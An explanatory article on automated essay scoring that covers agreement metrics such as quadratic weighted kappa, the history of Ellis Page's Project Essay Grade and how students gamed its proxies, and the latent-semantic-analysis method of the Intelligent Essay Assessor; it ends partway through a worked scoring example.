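# Automated essay scoring since 1966: what it measures and how it has been gamed

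## How computers score essays, and how their scores are judged

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program to give student writing the score that a trained human rater would give it. The American researcher Ellis Page began the work in the 1960s, and testing organisations now use such programs on admissions tests, language tests and state school exams. They do so largely because they have many essays to score quickly and to the same standard. In 2012 more than 655,000 people took the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, and each wrote two essays, for a total of about 1.3 million, according to Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*.

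A program that scores essays is called a scoring engine. Engines process text in very different ways, but the procedure for building and checking them has changed much less.

### From writing task to score

Scoring starts with a writing task and a rubric, which sets out the criteria for each score level. One GRE task, for example, asks the writer to take a position on an issue and defend it. Li and Ng reprint the GRE criteria for the top score of 6 in *Automated Essay Scoring*: a clear and insightful position, compelling reasons or examples, connected and well-organised ideas, effective vocabulary, varied sentences, and a command of standard written English that still allows for minor errors.

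A holistic score is a single number for the whole essay, while a trait score covers one quality, such as organisation or grammar. Most research has gone into holistic scoring, partly because the organisers of large exams want it. Holistic scores are less useful in a classroom, because a low one gives a student "essentially no feedback" on what to fix, according to Ke and Ng's *Automated Essay Scoring*.

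The testing organisation then recruits raters, trains them on the rubric, certifies them and keeps checking their work. Usually two raters score each essay independently, and another may settle a large difference. To produce a single score, some programmes add the two scores, some average them, and some take the higher.

Now the engine's builder fits a program to those scores. In the older designs the builder chooses features, which are measurable properties of a text such as its number of words or its rate of spelling errors. Many features are proxies: they go along with a quality of writing without being that quality. Rare words, for instance, can stand in for precise word choice. A statistical procedure such as linear regression then gives each feature a weight, so that

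predicted score = constant + weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

comes as close as possible to the raters' scores across all the training essays. A neural scorer skips the hand-picked features and learns its own from the text. Either way, the program receives essays and numbers, and anything that reliably separates the 4s from the 2s in that pile can end up in the score, whether or not the rubric mentions it.

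The last step is to test the program on essays that were not used in training, because a flexible enough program could reproduce its training scores by memorising them. Much research uses ASAP, a public collection of US school essays on eight writing tasks. For the first task, *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) lists 1,070 essays for training, 357 for development (choosing between versions of a program) and 357 for the final test. The test is easier than it may look because all of these essays answer the same task. Li and Ng note that performance often drops considerably on essays written for a new task.

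### How far human readers agree

The procedure treats the raters' scores as the right answers. In 1961 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces the GRE, published *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, a study of how capable readers grade essays without a rubric. Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers sort 300 essays by college freshmen into nine grades. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives.

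Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe the design in *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (2020). The freshmen wrote on four topics as homework. The researchers kept essays on two of the topics and used scores on the verbal part of the SAT, a college admissions test, to make sure the sample ranged from weak to strong writers. They told the readers to apply "whatever hunches, intuitions, or preferences you normally use" and to write short comments on what they liked and disliked.

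The grades scattered widely. Of the 300 papers, 94% received seven, eight or all nine of the possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. (Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line: 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises.)

To find a pattern in the disagreement, Diederich and colleagues correlated every reader with every other and used factor analysis, a method that looks for groups whose members agree with one another more than with everybody else. Five groups came out, which they called schools of thought. The comments then gave away what each school cared about most:

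- ideas: relevance, clarity, development and persuasiveness
- form: organisation, coherence and, a little oddly, spelling
- flavor: style, originality, interest and sincerity
- mechanics: punctuation, grammar and sentence structure
- wording: the choice of words, including clichés

So an original but badly punctuated essay could do well with one school and poorly with another, and neither would be misreading it.

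It is easy to read too much into the study, because its readers were untrained and used private standards, and the researchers had set out to expose disagreement. They also found substantial agreement on general merit, although random variation and personal taste made up more than half of the variability in grades. An older ETS study, Torgerson and Green's *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (1950), had found a similar pattern with 20 readers and 38 essays, with one large common factor and three weak groupings that could have been chance. The common core of agreement therefore seems better supported than the exact count of five schools. Later critics accused the 1961 study of reducing writing to a checklist. Haswell had been one of them, but in *Paul B. Diederich?* (2014) he came to think that Diederich wanted a shared vocabulary in which teachers could argue out their differences.

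Rubrics and training are the usual remedy when readers disagree, and they help. In a 1946 article summarised in Haswell and Elliot's *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (2019), Diederich reported that readers' marks drew closer after they had graded the same four or five papers and compared results. Once they agreed on common standards, only about one paper in ten or twelve needed a second look.

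Even trained raters make systematic errors. Some are consistently harsh or lenient, and standards drift over time. In the halo effect, one striking feature of an essay affects how a rater judges the rest of it. Zhang lists these errors alongside "scale shrinkage", a reluctance to use the top and bottom scores, and warns that an engine fitted to human scores can reproduce them all.

### Four measures of agreement

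Exact agreement is the share of essays to which two scorers give the same score. Researchers usually compute adjacent agreement as the share on which the two scores differ by no more than one point. On a short scale, this measure can make an engine look more accurate than it is. On a scale of 1 to 4, for example, an engine that gave every essay a 2 would differ by more than one point only on essays that the other scorer gave a 4.

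Correlation has a different weakness, because it stays the same when one scorer marks every essay higher by the same amount. If a rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3 and an engine gives them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1 but the exact agreement is zero.

The field's standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. It corrects for chance and counts large disagreements far more heavily than small ones. Li and Ng give the formula:

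QWK = 1 − (Σ WᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ WᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where Wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here i is the rater's score, j is the engine's score and N is the number of score levels. Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got i from the rater and j from the engine. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the engine's scores were assigned to the essays at random. W is the penalty for disagreement. On a scale of 1 to 4, it is 0 for a match, 1/9 for a miss of one point, 4/9 for two points and 1 for three. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when the disagreement is as large as chance would produce, and negative when it is larger.

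In an invented example, one rater and two engines score ten essays from 1 to 4. The full-range engine uses all four scores, while the middle-only engine gives only 2s and 3s.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Full-range engine | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Middle-only engine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

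The divisor (N − 1)², which is 9 here, appears above and below the line and cancels, so plain squared differences will do.

The full-range engine is off by one point on each of essays B, E, H and I, so its observed disagreement is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

The chance figure comes from pairing each of the rater's ten scores with each of the engine's ten, which makes 100 pairs. The rater's single 1 is paired with two 1s, three 2s, three 3s and two 4s, and the squared differences add up to 0 + 3 + 12 + 18 = 33. Each of the rater's 2s contributes 2 + 0 + 3 + 8 = 13, so the four of them add 52. Both sets of scores are symmetrical, so the 3s add another 52 and the 4 another 33. The total is 170 for 100 pairs, or 17 for ten essays. QWK is therefore 1 − 4/17, about 0.76.

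The middle-only engine differs from the rater only on essays A and J, by one point each, so the observed disagreement is 2. The disagreement expected by chance comes from comparing each of the rater's scores with the engine's five 2s and five 3s. The squared differences total 25 for the rater's 1 (5 + 20), 20 for the four 2s, 20 for the four 3s and 25 for the 4. The sum is 90 over 100 pairs, or 9 for ten essays, so QWK is 1 − 2/9, about 0.78.

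So the engine that cannot recognise the worst essay or the best one comes out ahead. It also wins on exact agreement (80% against 60%) and on correlation (0.87 against 0.79), and both engines have adjacent agreement of 100%. An approximation in Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, makes the reason visible:

QWK ≈ correlation × 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

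where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set of scores. Bunching scores in the middle shrinks one of the standard deviations, and the fraction falls below 1. Here the standard deviations are 0.81 for the rater and 0.50 for the middle-only engine, the fraction is 0.90, and the engine loses only a tenth of its high correlation. The trick does depend on extreme essays being scarce. With two 1s, three 2s, three 3s and two 4s from the rater, the same engine would drop to 0.69.

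Real engines also favor middle scores. The most accurate method in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) did poorly on scores of 1, 2, 5 and 6. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), a large language model sorted 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, into low, medium and high bands. It put 60.1% of them in the medium band, compared with 54.3% for ETS, and rated 27% of the high essays medium. Its QWK was still 0.702 and its adjacent agreement 99.98%. With three bands, only confusing low with high reduces adjacent agreement, so the 99.98% is less impressive than it sounds. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that both human and machine scores clustered around their averages.

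Under a common rule of thumb, an engine can be used alongside human raters if its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) with them is at least 0.70. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, by Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, shows how unreliable a fixed threshold can be. If one scorer gives three essays 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 1 and 3, QWK is 0.50. If both give the third essay a 4 instead, QWK rises to just under 0.79. QWK can also be low when scorers agree on nearly every essay, if almost all the essays get the same score. In another of the paper's examples, two scorers differ on four essays out of 1,000, and QWK is only 0.49 because chance alone would produce nearly complete agreement.

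On longer score scales, QWK can stay high while exact agreement falls. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* reports a QWK of 0.721 for each of two ASAP writing tasks, but exact agreement is 65.3% on the task with final scores from 2 to 12 and 29.2% on the one with scores from 2 to 24. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, want the field to move to other measures, particularly variants of Gwet's AC2. QWK remains the standard for now, and it is most informative when reported with exact agreement and the spread of scores.

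### What "as good as a human" compares

Researchers often compare an engine's QWK with the QWK between two human raters. The human figure averages 0.754 over the eight writing tasks in ASAP and 0.501 on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners with six trait scores each. Uto shows that agreement between human raters is not an upper limit on an engine's QWK.

A rater's score can be modeled as a true score plus random error, where the true score is the average that a large population of raters would give. If two raters correlate at about 0.754, then roughly 75% of the variance in one rater's scores is true variance and 25% is error. Averaging two raters' scores halves the error variance, which raises the true share to about 86%. An engine that always predicted the true score would correlate with that average at about 0.93, the square root of 0.86. Two human raters correlate at only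 about 0.754 because both of their scores contain the full error.

The more useful benchmark is how well one further human rater would agree with the averaged score. Uto estimates this agreement at 0.805 for ASAP. An ordinary neural scorer averaged 0.752, close to the human–human figure of 0.754 but below this benchmark. On ELLIPSE, the same design averaged 0.538, which is above the human–human figure but below the 0.577 expected of one more rater. Stronger published systems exceed this benchmark on both collections, though with slightly different set-ups.

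The calculation assumes that raters err independently. If they share a bias, for instance towards neat and conventional essays, averaging their scores does not remove it, and an engine that copies the bias is judged accurate.

### Construct and validity

A test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure, in this case writing. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct. Agreement with raters is one kind of evidence, but an engine can agree with raters even when there is little other evidence that its scores measure writing ability. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* reports that, on one writing task, students' demographic features alone predicted the scores with 81% accuracy. An engine that used only those features would agree with the raters fairly often without processing any of the essays' text.

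An essay score can misrepresent the construct it is meant to measure in two ways. It can leave out part of the construct, which measurement specialists call construct underrepresentation. Zhang wrote that the scoring engines of 2013, for example, could not directly assess argument, critical thinking, creativity or awareness of an audience, and were poorly suited to checking whether a claim was true. A score can also reflect something outside the construct, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. Zhang thought that padding and needlessly complicated words, among other things, might raise a score.

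The two failures often occur together. If an engine has no measure of argument but longer essays in the training set tend to be better argued, the fitted weights will make length a proxy for argument. Human scores can have both failures too. A rater impressed by tidy punctuation may overlook a weak argument.

### Grammaticality, cohesion and relevance

Three qualities of writing come up again and again in the design of engines.

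Grammaticality is how closely a text follows the rules of the written language. For example, "The results was surprising" breaks a rule of agreement, because the plural subject "results" needs "were".

Cohesion is the set of links in wording and reference that tie sentences together, such as "as a result" and "she" in "Maria missed the bus. As a result, she was late for the exam." Coherence is the sense that the text as a whole makes to a reader. "Maria missed the bus. As a result, she has two brothers" has the same links but is not coherent.

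Relevance is how closely an essay addresses its writing task. If the task is to discuss whether schools should ban phones, even a well-written history of the telephone has low relevance.

Ke and Ng rank essay qualities roughly by how hard they are to score automatically, with grammaticality among the easiest, relevance harder and cohesion harder still. The ELLIPSE figures in Uto fit that order for grammar and cohesion, the two of these qualities they cover. Human raters agree about equally well on grammar (QWK 0.522) and cohesion (0.504), but the ordinary neural scorer reaches 0.592 on grammar and 0.476 on cohesion, its best and worst results among the six traits.

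### Scoring errors and gaming

If a student answers the task as well as she can and the engine gives her a 2 where the raters would have given a 3, that is an ordinary scoring error on a good-faith essay. The test on unseen essays is meant to measure such errors, and QWK summarizes them, with the weaknesses described above.

Gaming is writing to raise the score without improving the writing. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani list tactics that include repeating paragraphs, swapping plain words for fancier ones, reusing the wording of the writing task, and adding stock phrases that give the structure of an argument but no content. These tactics exploit how the engine was fitted. It gives weight to a proxy because, among people who are trying to write well, the proxy goes along with quality. A writer who knows or guesses the proxy can supply it without the quality, and the engine still gives it the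 same weight.

A high QWK is weak evidence that an engine can resist gaming. If nearly all the test essays were written in good faith, QWK mainly measures how well the engine scores such essays, and an engine with a QWK of 0.80 might still give top marks to a page of repeated paragraphs. Checking for this requires adversarial inputs, which are texts written or altered to draw a wrong score.

Testing organisations add filters and advisories, which flag unusual essays and either send them to a person or withhold their scores. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, who worked at ETS, call the result a "cat-and-mouse game" because developers cannot foresee every tactic and may have to react to new ones after test-takers are already using them. They give this as one reason why standardised tests often use a human rater alongside the engine. Zhang concedes that long memorised passages and sophisticated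 vocabulary may sway human raters too.

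## Project Essay Grade: scoring by proxies

Ellis Page taught high-school English in the early 1950s and spent his weekends grading. He told Viadero (1995), in *Magic Marker*, that the maths teachers did not have a box of papers to take home. In *Project Essay Grade* (2003), his history of the work, he recalled that one assignment could bring in 150 essays. He believed that students learn to write by writing, and that marking kept teachers from assigning enough writing.

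In 1964 Page went to a meeting at Harvard where computer researchers were analysing English text for purposes such as studying responses to inkblot tests. That December he started Project Essay Grade (PEG) at the University of Connecticut. The College Board, whose readers graded hundreds of thousands of essays a year by hand, provided pilot money in February 1965, and the US Office of Education added a much larger sum in June 1966.

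### Trins and proxes

Page chose to have a program predict the grade that a good reader would give an essay, by whatever means worked, rather than analyse the essay as that reader would. His reason, in a 1966 article quoted by Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, was that nobody understood the psychology of judging essays well enough to program it, and experts' explanations of their own judgments had proved too fuzzy to use.

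Page coined the words "trin" and "prox." A trin is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice. A prox is something a computer can count that approximates a trin or correlates with it. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), Page paired apt word choice with the proportion of uncommon words, which his program found by checking each word against a stored list of common ones. Miller's later review, *Essay Assessment with Latent Semantic Analysis*, quotes Page's pair for sentence complexity, and another by Palmer, Williams and Dreher, *Automated Essay Grading System Applied to a First Year University Subject* (2002), quotes his pair for fluency.

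| Trin | Prox |
|---|---|
| Apt word choice | Proportion of uncommon words |
| Complex sentences | Proportion of prepositions or subordinating conjunctions ("although", "because") |
| Fluency | Number of words |

Ellis Page counted prepositions as a substitute for measuring sentence complexity, because the programs of 1966 could not reliably work out the structure of a sentence.

### The first experiment

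Accounts of the first experiment differ slightly. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani report that the 1966 article covered 276 high-school essays and 32 features, with an adjusted multiple correlation of 0.65. Page's 1967 paper, which lists all the proxies, reports 272 essays, 30 proxies and a multiple correlation of 0.71.

A multiple correlation is the correlation between the human scores and the fitted equation's scores. It overstates how well an equation with many weights would predict scores on new essays, because some of the weights will fit accidents of the sample. The usual correction for 30 weights and 272 essays lowers 0.71 to about 0.67, so the two accounts are close. At 0.65, the equation accounts for about 42% of the variance in the teachers' average scores.

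The students were in grades 8 to 12, and at least four teachers independently judged the overall quality of each essay. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards. A program on an IBM 7040 computer then counted the proxies, and a standard regression program chose the weights that best predicted the teachers' judgments. These are nine of the thirty:

| Proxy | Correlation with teachers' judgments | Weight in the equation |
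|---|---|---|
| Spread of word lengths (standard deviation) | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Words on a list of common words | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Commas | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Length of essay in words | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Prepositions | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| Average sentence length | 0.04 | −0.13 |

The two columns differ because a weight reflects only what a proxy adds to the others in the equation. For example, essays full of common words did badly, but they also tend to have short words, so the word-length proxies already provide most of that information.

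Page had suggested subordinating conjunctions as a sign of mature sentences, but essays with more of them got slightly lower marks. The method can work even if the researcher's theory is wrong, because the regression uses whatever predicts the marks.

To test the equation on new students, Page took weights from 138 essays and used them to score 138 essays by other students. He printed a table of correlations among five "judges", four teachers and the computer, under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" He called the five indistinguishable from a practical point of view. The computer's scores correlated with those of the four teachers at 0.48 to 0.53, and the teachers' scores correlated with one another at 0.44 to 0.61.

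That is roughly right, though the teachers' average correlation was slightly higher (0.55, compared with 0.50 for the computer). Agreement between two teachers is also a low standard for a machine, as Uto's argument implies. If the teachers' errors were independent, a program that predicted the true score would have correlated with each of them at about 0.74. PEG was well short of that, but its result was still remarkable for a program that relied on simple measures such as the number of commas.

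### Scoring one essay

PEG's equation multiplies each proxy by its weight and adds the results to a constant. Page's published weights are for standardised values, which measure how many standard deviations each proxy is above or below its average. With these values, the constant is zero.

Take an invented essay of 400 words with 22 commas and 10 spelling errors. The averages and standard deviations below are invented too, but the weights are Page's. The essay is average on the other 26 proxies, so they add nothing. (Page also transformed some of his counts first, which the example ignores.)

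| Proxy | Average | Standard deviation | This essay | Distance from average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 300 | 100 | 400 | +1.0 | 0.32 | +0.32 |
| Spread of word lengths | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 | +0.5 | 0.30 | +0.15 |
| Spelling errors | 6 | 4 | 10 | +1.0 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Commas | 14 | 8 | 22 | +1.0 | 0.09 | +0.09 |

The contributions add up to 0.43, so the predicted score is 0.43 standard deviations above average. If the teachers' scores average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the prediction is 3.0 + 0.43 × 0.8, or about 3.3.

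The writer made four more spelling errors than average, and adding about 40 words of any kind would cancel the penalty in the equation.

### Originality

Page anticipated most of the problems. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani quote three objections from his 1966 article, and the first concerns the gifted student who is "off-beat and original". Page answered that such a student would fare little worse with a computer than with an average human reader, because originality is subjective. He added that if research found measurable signs of originality, a programmer could include them.

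In 1966 Page brought together 32 English teachers from Connecticut schools to rate 256 essays for ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity, traits he had partly adapted from Diederich. Eight teachers rated each essay. They agreed least about creativity and most about mechanics. Page then used the same 30 proxies to predict each trait. After correction for the number of proxies, the multiple correlation was 0.66 for creativity and 0.64 for mechanics, with organisation the lowest at 0.55. A further correction, which estimates how well the equation would predict perfectly reliable ratings, raised the correlation for creativity to 0.78 and for mechanics to only 0.69. Page concluded that the difficulty with creativity lay in the human ratings, not in the machine.

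Word lengths and punctuation counts are unlikely to have captured creativity better than they captured mechanics. A halo effect is a more likely explanation. In his 2003 history, Page accepts that trait ratings correlate strongly and that many judges give one overall opinion. The equation may have been predicting that overall opinion for all five traits.

A correlation over 256 mostly ordinary essays is also the wrong test of this objection, because a program could badly misjudge the two or three off-beat ones and barely lower the correlation. Page was right that a single human reader might misjudge them too, but a second reader may judge them more fairly, while a program will give the same essay the same score every time.

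### Conning the program

The next objection was that a shrewd student could "just put in the proxies" and get a good grade.

Five students write in good faith. Their essays deserve scores from 1 to 5, and the engine's only proxy is length.

| Student | Quality | Words | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 300 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 400 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 300 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 400 | 4 |

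The line that best fits these essays is predicted score = words ÷ 100. The predicted score correlates with quality at 0.77, which happens to be the multiple correlation that Page's improved programs had reached by May 1967. Length works as a proxy here because students with more to say tend to write more.

Now student A learns that longer essays get higher scores and copies out her 100 words five times. Her essay has 500 words and a predicted score of 5, the highest in the class, but its quality is still 1 at best. Across the five essays, the correlation between predicted score and quality falls from 0.77 to −0.38. The equation is the same, but one essay is now long for a different reason, which the equation doesn't take into account.

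If all five students pad their essays by 200 words, every predicted score rises by 2, but the correlation stays at 0.77 because adding a constant doesn't change it. If they all pad to exactly 500 words, every predicted score is 5 and length no longer distinguishes one student from another. The builder could refit the equation to padded essays, which would shrink the weight on length, but this would also lose the information that length gave about students who weren't padding.

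Page gave several answers to this objection over the years, and they are not equally good.

One argument was that students taking a real test would write in good faith, because few would want to risk failing. This applies to pranksters, but not to a student who pads her essay because she wants to pass.

He also proposed flagging strange essays for a person to read. PEG had a routine that looked for common vulgarities, and in his 2003 history he wrote that its many other measurements could pick out bizarre essays, though he admitted that nobody had shown it could do so comprehensively. These flags could still miss a padded 500-word essay, because its counts may be normal.

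Page also said that a typical PEG model had 30 to 40 proxies, too many to coach at once, and that a student who had mastered them all would probably be a good writer anyway. But a cheat could gain a lot by changing only two. In the 1967 equation, essay length and the spread of word lengths had weights of 0.32 and 0.30, and no other proxy had a weight above 0.14.

Page's team planned to keep the later proxies secret. Page told Viadero that the only tips a coaching company could offer were things like staying on the subject. Secrecy makes gaming harder, but Page had published his first list, and Miller remarks that even students know longer essays get better marks. Secrecy also stops teachers and outside researchers from checking what a score depends on.

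A technical fix did more to limit the reward for length. Later versions used a root of the word count instead of the count itself, and Palmer and colleagues mention the fourth root. Padding still raises the score, but by less as the essay gets longer. Going from 400 to 600 words adds about two-thirds as much as going from 200 to 400, and going from 600 to 800 adds about half as much.

His most convincing answer was a 1995 recommendation that at least one person look at every essay the computer graded, "at least for now". A human reader would notice student A's trick immediately, but that protection comes from the reader, not the program, and using readers reduces the saving that made the machine attractive.

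By then at least one student had fooled it. Nicolas Wright told Viadero that he got a high score for a grammatical but absurd essay against opening an outdoor recreation club for children, in which he warned of tsunamis, sharks in the pools and rabid aardvarks. This is one student's recollection, but the score is what one would expect from an engine whose proxies mostly measure style. The first organised attempt to fool a scoring engine came later, against e-rater.

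### Content

Page's remaining objection was that the grader of an essay in a subject such as history should check that what the student says makes sense, not only that the commas are in the right places.

In his 1967 paper, Page outlined a plan for an ideal grader. It would parse each sentence, work out what the pronouns refer to, break the essay into elementary propositions, and compare these with the propositions in a master essay, allowing for synonyms. Page acknowledged that four of the most important routines were far from perfected anywhere. He also wrote that his existing programs "largely ignored order and sequence", although word order is crucial to a human reader.

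The system Page built was simpler. In a later experiment in junior and senior high schools, covering four subject areas, PEG combined counts of subject vocabulary and its synonyms with the proxies for style. The combination predicted teachers' grades better than either part alone, but it still relied on proxies, with keywords standing in for knowledge. Miller gives the example of a student who consistently confuses left and right when describing the ventricles of the heart. A human grader might penalise that heavily, but PEG could not detect it.

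If PEG used only style proxies, an essay could score well without being on the subject. Rudner and Gagne (2001), in *An Overview of Three Approaches to Scoring Written Essays by Computer*, warn that PEG could give a high score to a well-written essay about baking a cake when the task was to explain the causes of the American Civil War. If so, Page's tip about staying on the subject was good advice for writers, but his engine could not be relied on to enforce it. Page had accurately described the problem of scoring content but left most of it for later.

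### Dismissal, sleep and return

Davis (1965) criticised three early papers from the project in *Look Upon Ayodha*, an ETS memorandum. Page and his colleague Dieter Paulus published a full report in 1968, but writing teachers dismissed their work as misguided, trivial and a dead end, according to Haswell in *Automatons and Automated Scoring*. Haswell, a writing teacher himself, thinks the profession was wrong to look away, because testing companies later developed the technology without writing teachers. Arthur Daigon, who had presented one of the papers Davis criticised, anticipated this in 1966, when he predicted that the first practical use would probably be in tests whose essays are never returned to the writers, perhaps large-scale ones.

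PEG was impractical at first because students wrote by hand, somebody had to punch every essay onto cards, and few schools had access to a computer. It went into what Page called "sleep mode" during the 1970s and early 1980s, until personal computers made the idea plausible again.

He restarted with essays from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of what students know. Rudner and Gagne describe his 1994 study of 495 essays from the 1988 survey and 599 from 1990, all by high-school seniors. The writing task asked whether a city should spend its recreation money on fixing up abandoned railroad tracks or converting an old warehouse. With 20 variables, PEG reached multiple correlations as high as 0.87, close to the apparent reliability of the groups of judges whose scores it was predicting. An equation fitted to one year's essays also predicted the other year's scores,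 which came from different students and judges, with a correlation of about 0.83. Palmer and colleagues cite a weaker result, a 26-variable equation whose correlations with raters ran from 0.389 to 0.743.

In a later, stricter test, ETS gave Page's team 1,314 essays from Praxis, a set of licensing tests for new teachers. The team fitted PEG to 1,014 of them and predicted scores for the other 300. ETS obtained four more ratings for each of the 300, bringing the total to six, and withheld the scores until the experiment was over. PEG's predictions correlated at about 0.88 with the average of the six ratings, higher than groups of two or three judges achieved. PEG's correlations with single judges were between 0.72 and 0.78.

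This is strong evidence of agreement on essays written in good faith. The candidates wrote on 72 topics, and Page took this as a sign that PEG could handle varied classroom work. The range of topics also suggests that the scores depended little on what candidates said about any particular topic.

Page had some evidence beyond PEG's agreement with human raters. His 2003 history cites studies by his collaborator Timothy Keith in which PEG scores correlated with objective tests and predicted course grades. These results support the claim that the scores reflected writing ability in the students tested, but they cannot show that the scores would still reflect it once students tailored their essays to the program.

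Critics said that PEG measured the wrong things. Page replied that testing programmes judge human raters by correlation and do not invite back those who agree poorly with the rest. By that measure, he wrote, PEG would be invited back. But a testing programme already knows that its human raters can read, which nobody could assume of PEG, and uses the correlations to find out whether they apply the standard consistently.

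Page calculated that a testing programme could save 97% of its grading costs if 1,000 scored essays were enough to fit a model for 100,000. By 1995 he and a partner had set up a small company, TruJudge Inc., to market PEG. According to Lamoreaux, in *Robo-Grader*, Page sold the system to Measurement Incorporated about two years before his death in May 2005. Lamoreaux also describes Utah using PEG as the only grader of essays on its state writing test, without the human reader Page had recommended in 1995.

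## The Intelligent Essay Assessor: scoring relevance by word meaning

Page's engine could give a high score to a well-written essay on the wrong subject. The Intelligent Essay Assessor, which the psychologists Thomas Landauer, Peter Foltz and Darrell Laham developed in the 1990s, scores an essay mainly on what it is about. *Software Said To Grade Essays for Content* (Viadero, 1998) traces it to ten years of work at the University of Colorado, which originally aimed to model on a computer how people learn words and language. Foltz recalls in Getting Smart's *Knowing The Score* that the developers formed a company, Knowledge Analysis Technologies, which the education company Pearson bought in 2004.

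The engine relies on latent semantic analysis, a statistical method for estimating how close two texts are in meaning. In *Automated Scoring and Annotation of Essays with the Intelligent Essay Assessor*, Landauer, Laham and Foltz state the method's central assumption, which is that adding up what the individual words mean gives the meaning of the whole passage.

### From a table of words to positions in a space

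The method starts with text on the subject, such as a course textbook, divided into passages. A program builds a table with a row for each word and a column for each passage. Each cell holds the number of times that word occurs in that passage.

The program then weights the counts. Landauer, Foltz and Laham (1998), in *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis*, give the usual formula:

weighted count = log(count + 1) / entropy of the word

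Entropy measures how widely a word is spread over the passages, and widely spread words get less weight. It is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in each passage. With logarithms to base 2, a word that occurs once in each of two passages has an entropy of 1, so each of its cells gets a weighted count of 1. A word that occurs once in each of 64 passages has an entropy of 6, so each of its cells gets 1/6.

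Next, a procedure called singular value decomposition rewrites the table as a set of dimensions, ordered by how much of the table's pattern each one accounts for. The program keeps only the largest few hundred. Each word now has a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position on those dimensions.

Three short texts are enough to show what this does:

1. The atrium pumps blood.
2. The ventricle pumps blood.
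3. The bank has money.

The example leaves out "the" and "has" and uses raw counts, because the entropy formula doesn't work for a word that occurs in only one passage.

| Word | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| atrium | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| ventricle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| pumps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| blood | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| bank | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
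| money | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This table has three dimensions, with sizes of 2.24, 1.41 and 1. Dropping the smallest, which separates text 1 from text 2, leaves one dimension for the two heart texts (a word's counts in them, added and divided by √2) and one for the bank text.

"Atrium" and "ventricle" never occur in the same text, so their rows in the original table have nothing in common. After the reduction they have the same position, because both occur with "pumps" and "blood". The method discards dimensions to make this kind of inference, and it works well on real text. Landauer and colleagues trained it on an encyclopedia and gave it 80 synonym questions from TOEFL. It got 65% right, the same as the average applicant to US colleges from a non-English-speaking country. After a correction for guessing, the score was 52.7% with 300 or 325 dimensions, but 15.8% with no reduction and 13.5%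 with two or three dimensions.

The vector of a whole text is the sum of its word vectors. (Some versions use the average, which points in the same direction.) The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

### How a new essay gets its score

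Raters first score a sample of essays on the writing task. The engine then computes the cosine between a new essay and every scored one and selects the most similar essays, typically ten. It averages their scores, giving more weight to essays with higher cosines.

Suppose the new essay is "The atrium pumps blood to the ventricle." Its vector is (4.24, 0), since 0.71 + 1.41 + 1.41 + 0.71 = 4.24. This miniature engine uses the nearest two of the three scored essays.

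| Scored essay | Rater's score | Vector | Cosine with new essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ventricle pumps blood. | 5 | (3.54, 0) | 1.00 |
| Blood is money in the bank. | 2 | (1.41, 2) | 0.58 |
| The bank has money. | 1 | (0, 2) | 0 |

The new essay's score is (1.00 × 5 + 0.58 × 2) / (1.00 + 0.58), or about 3.9.

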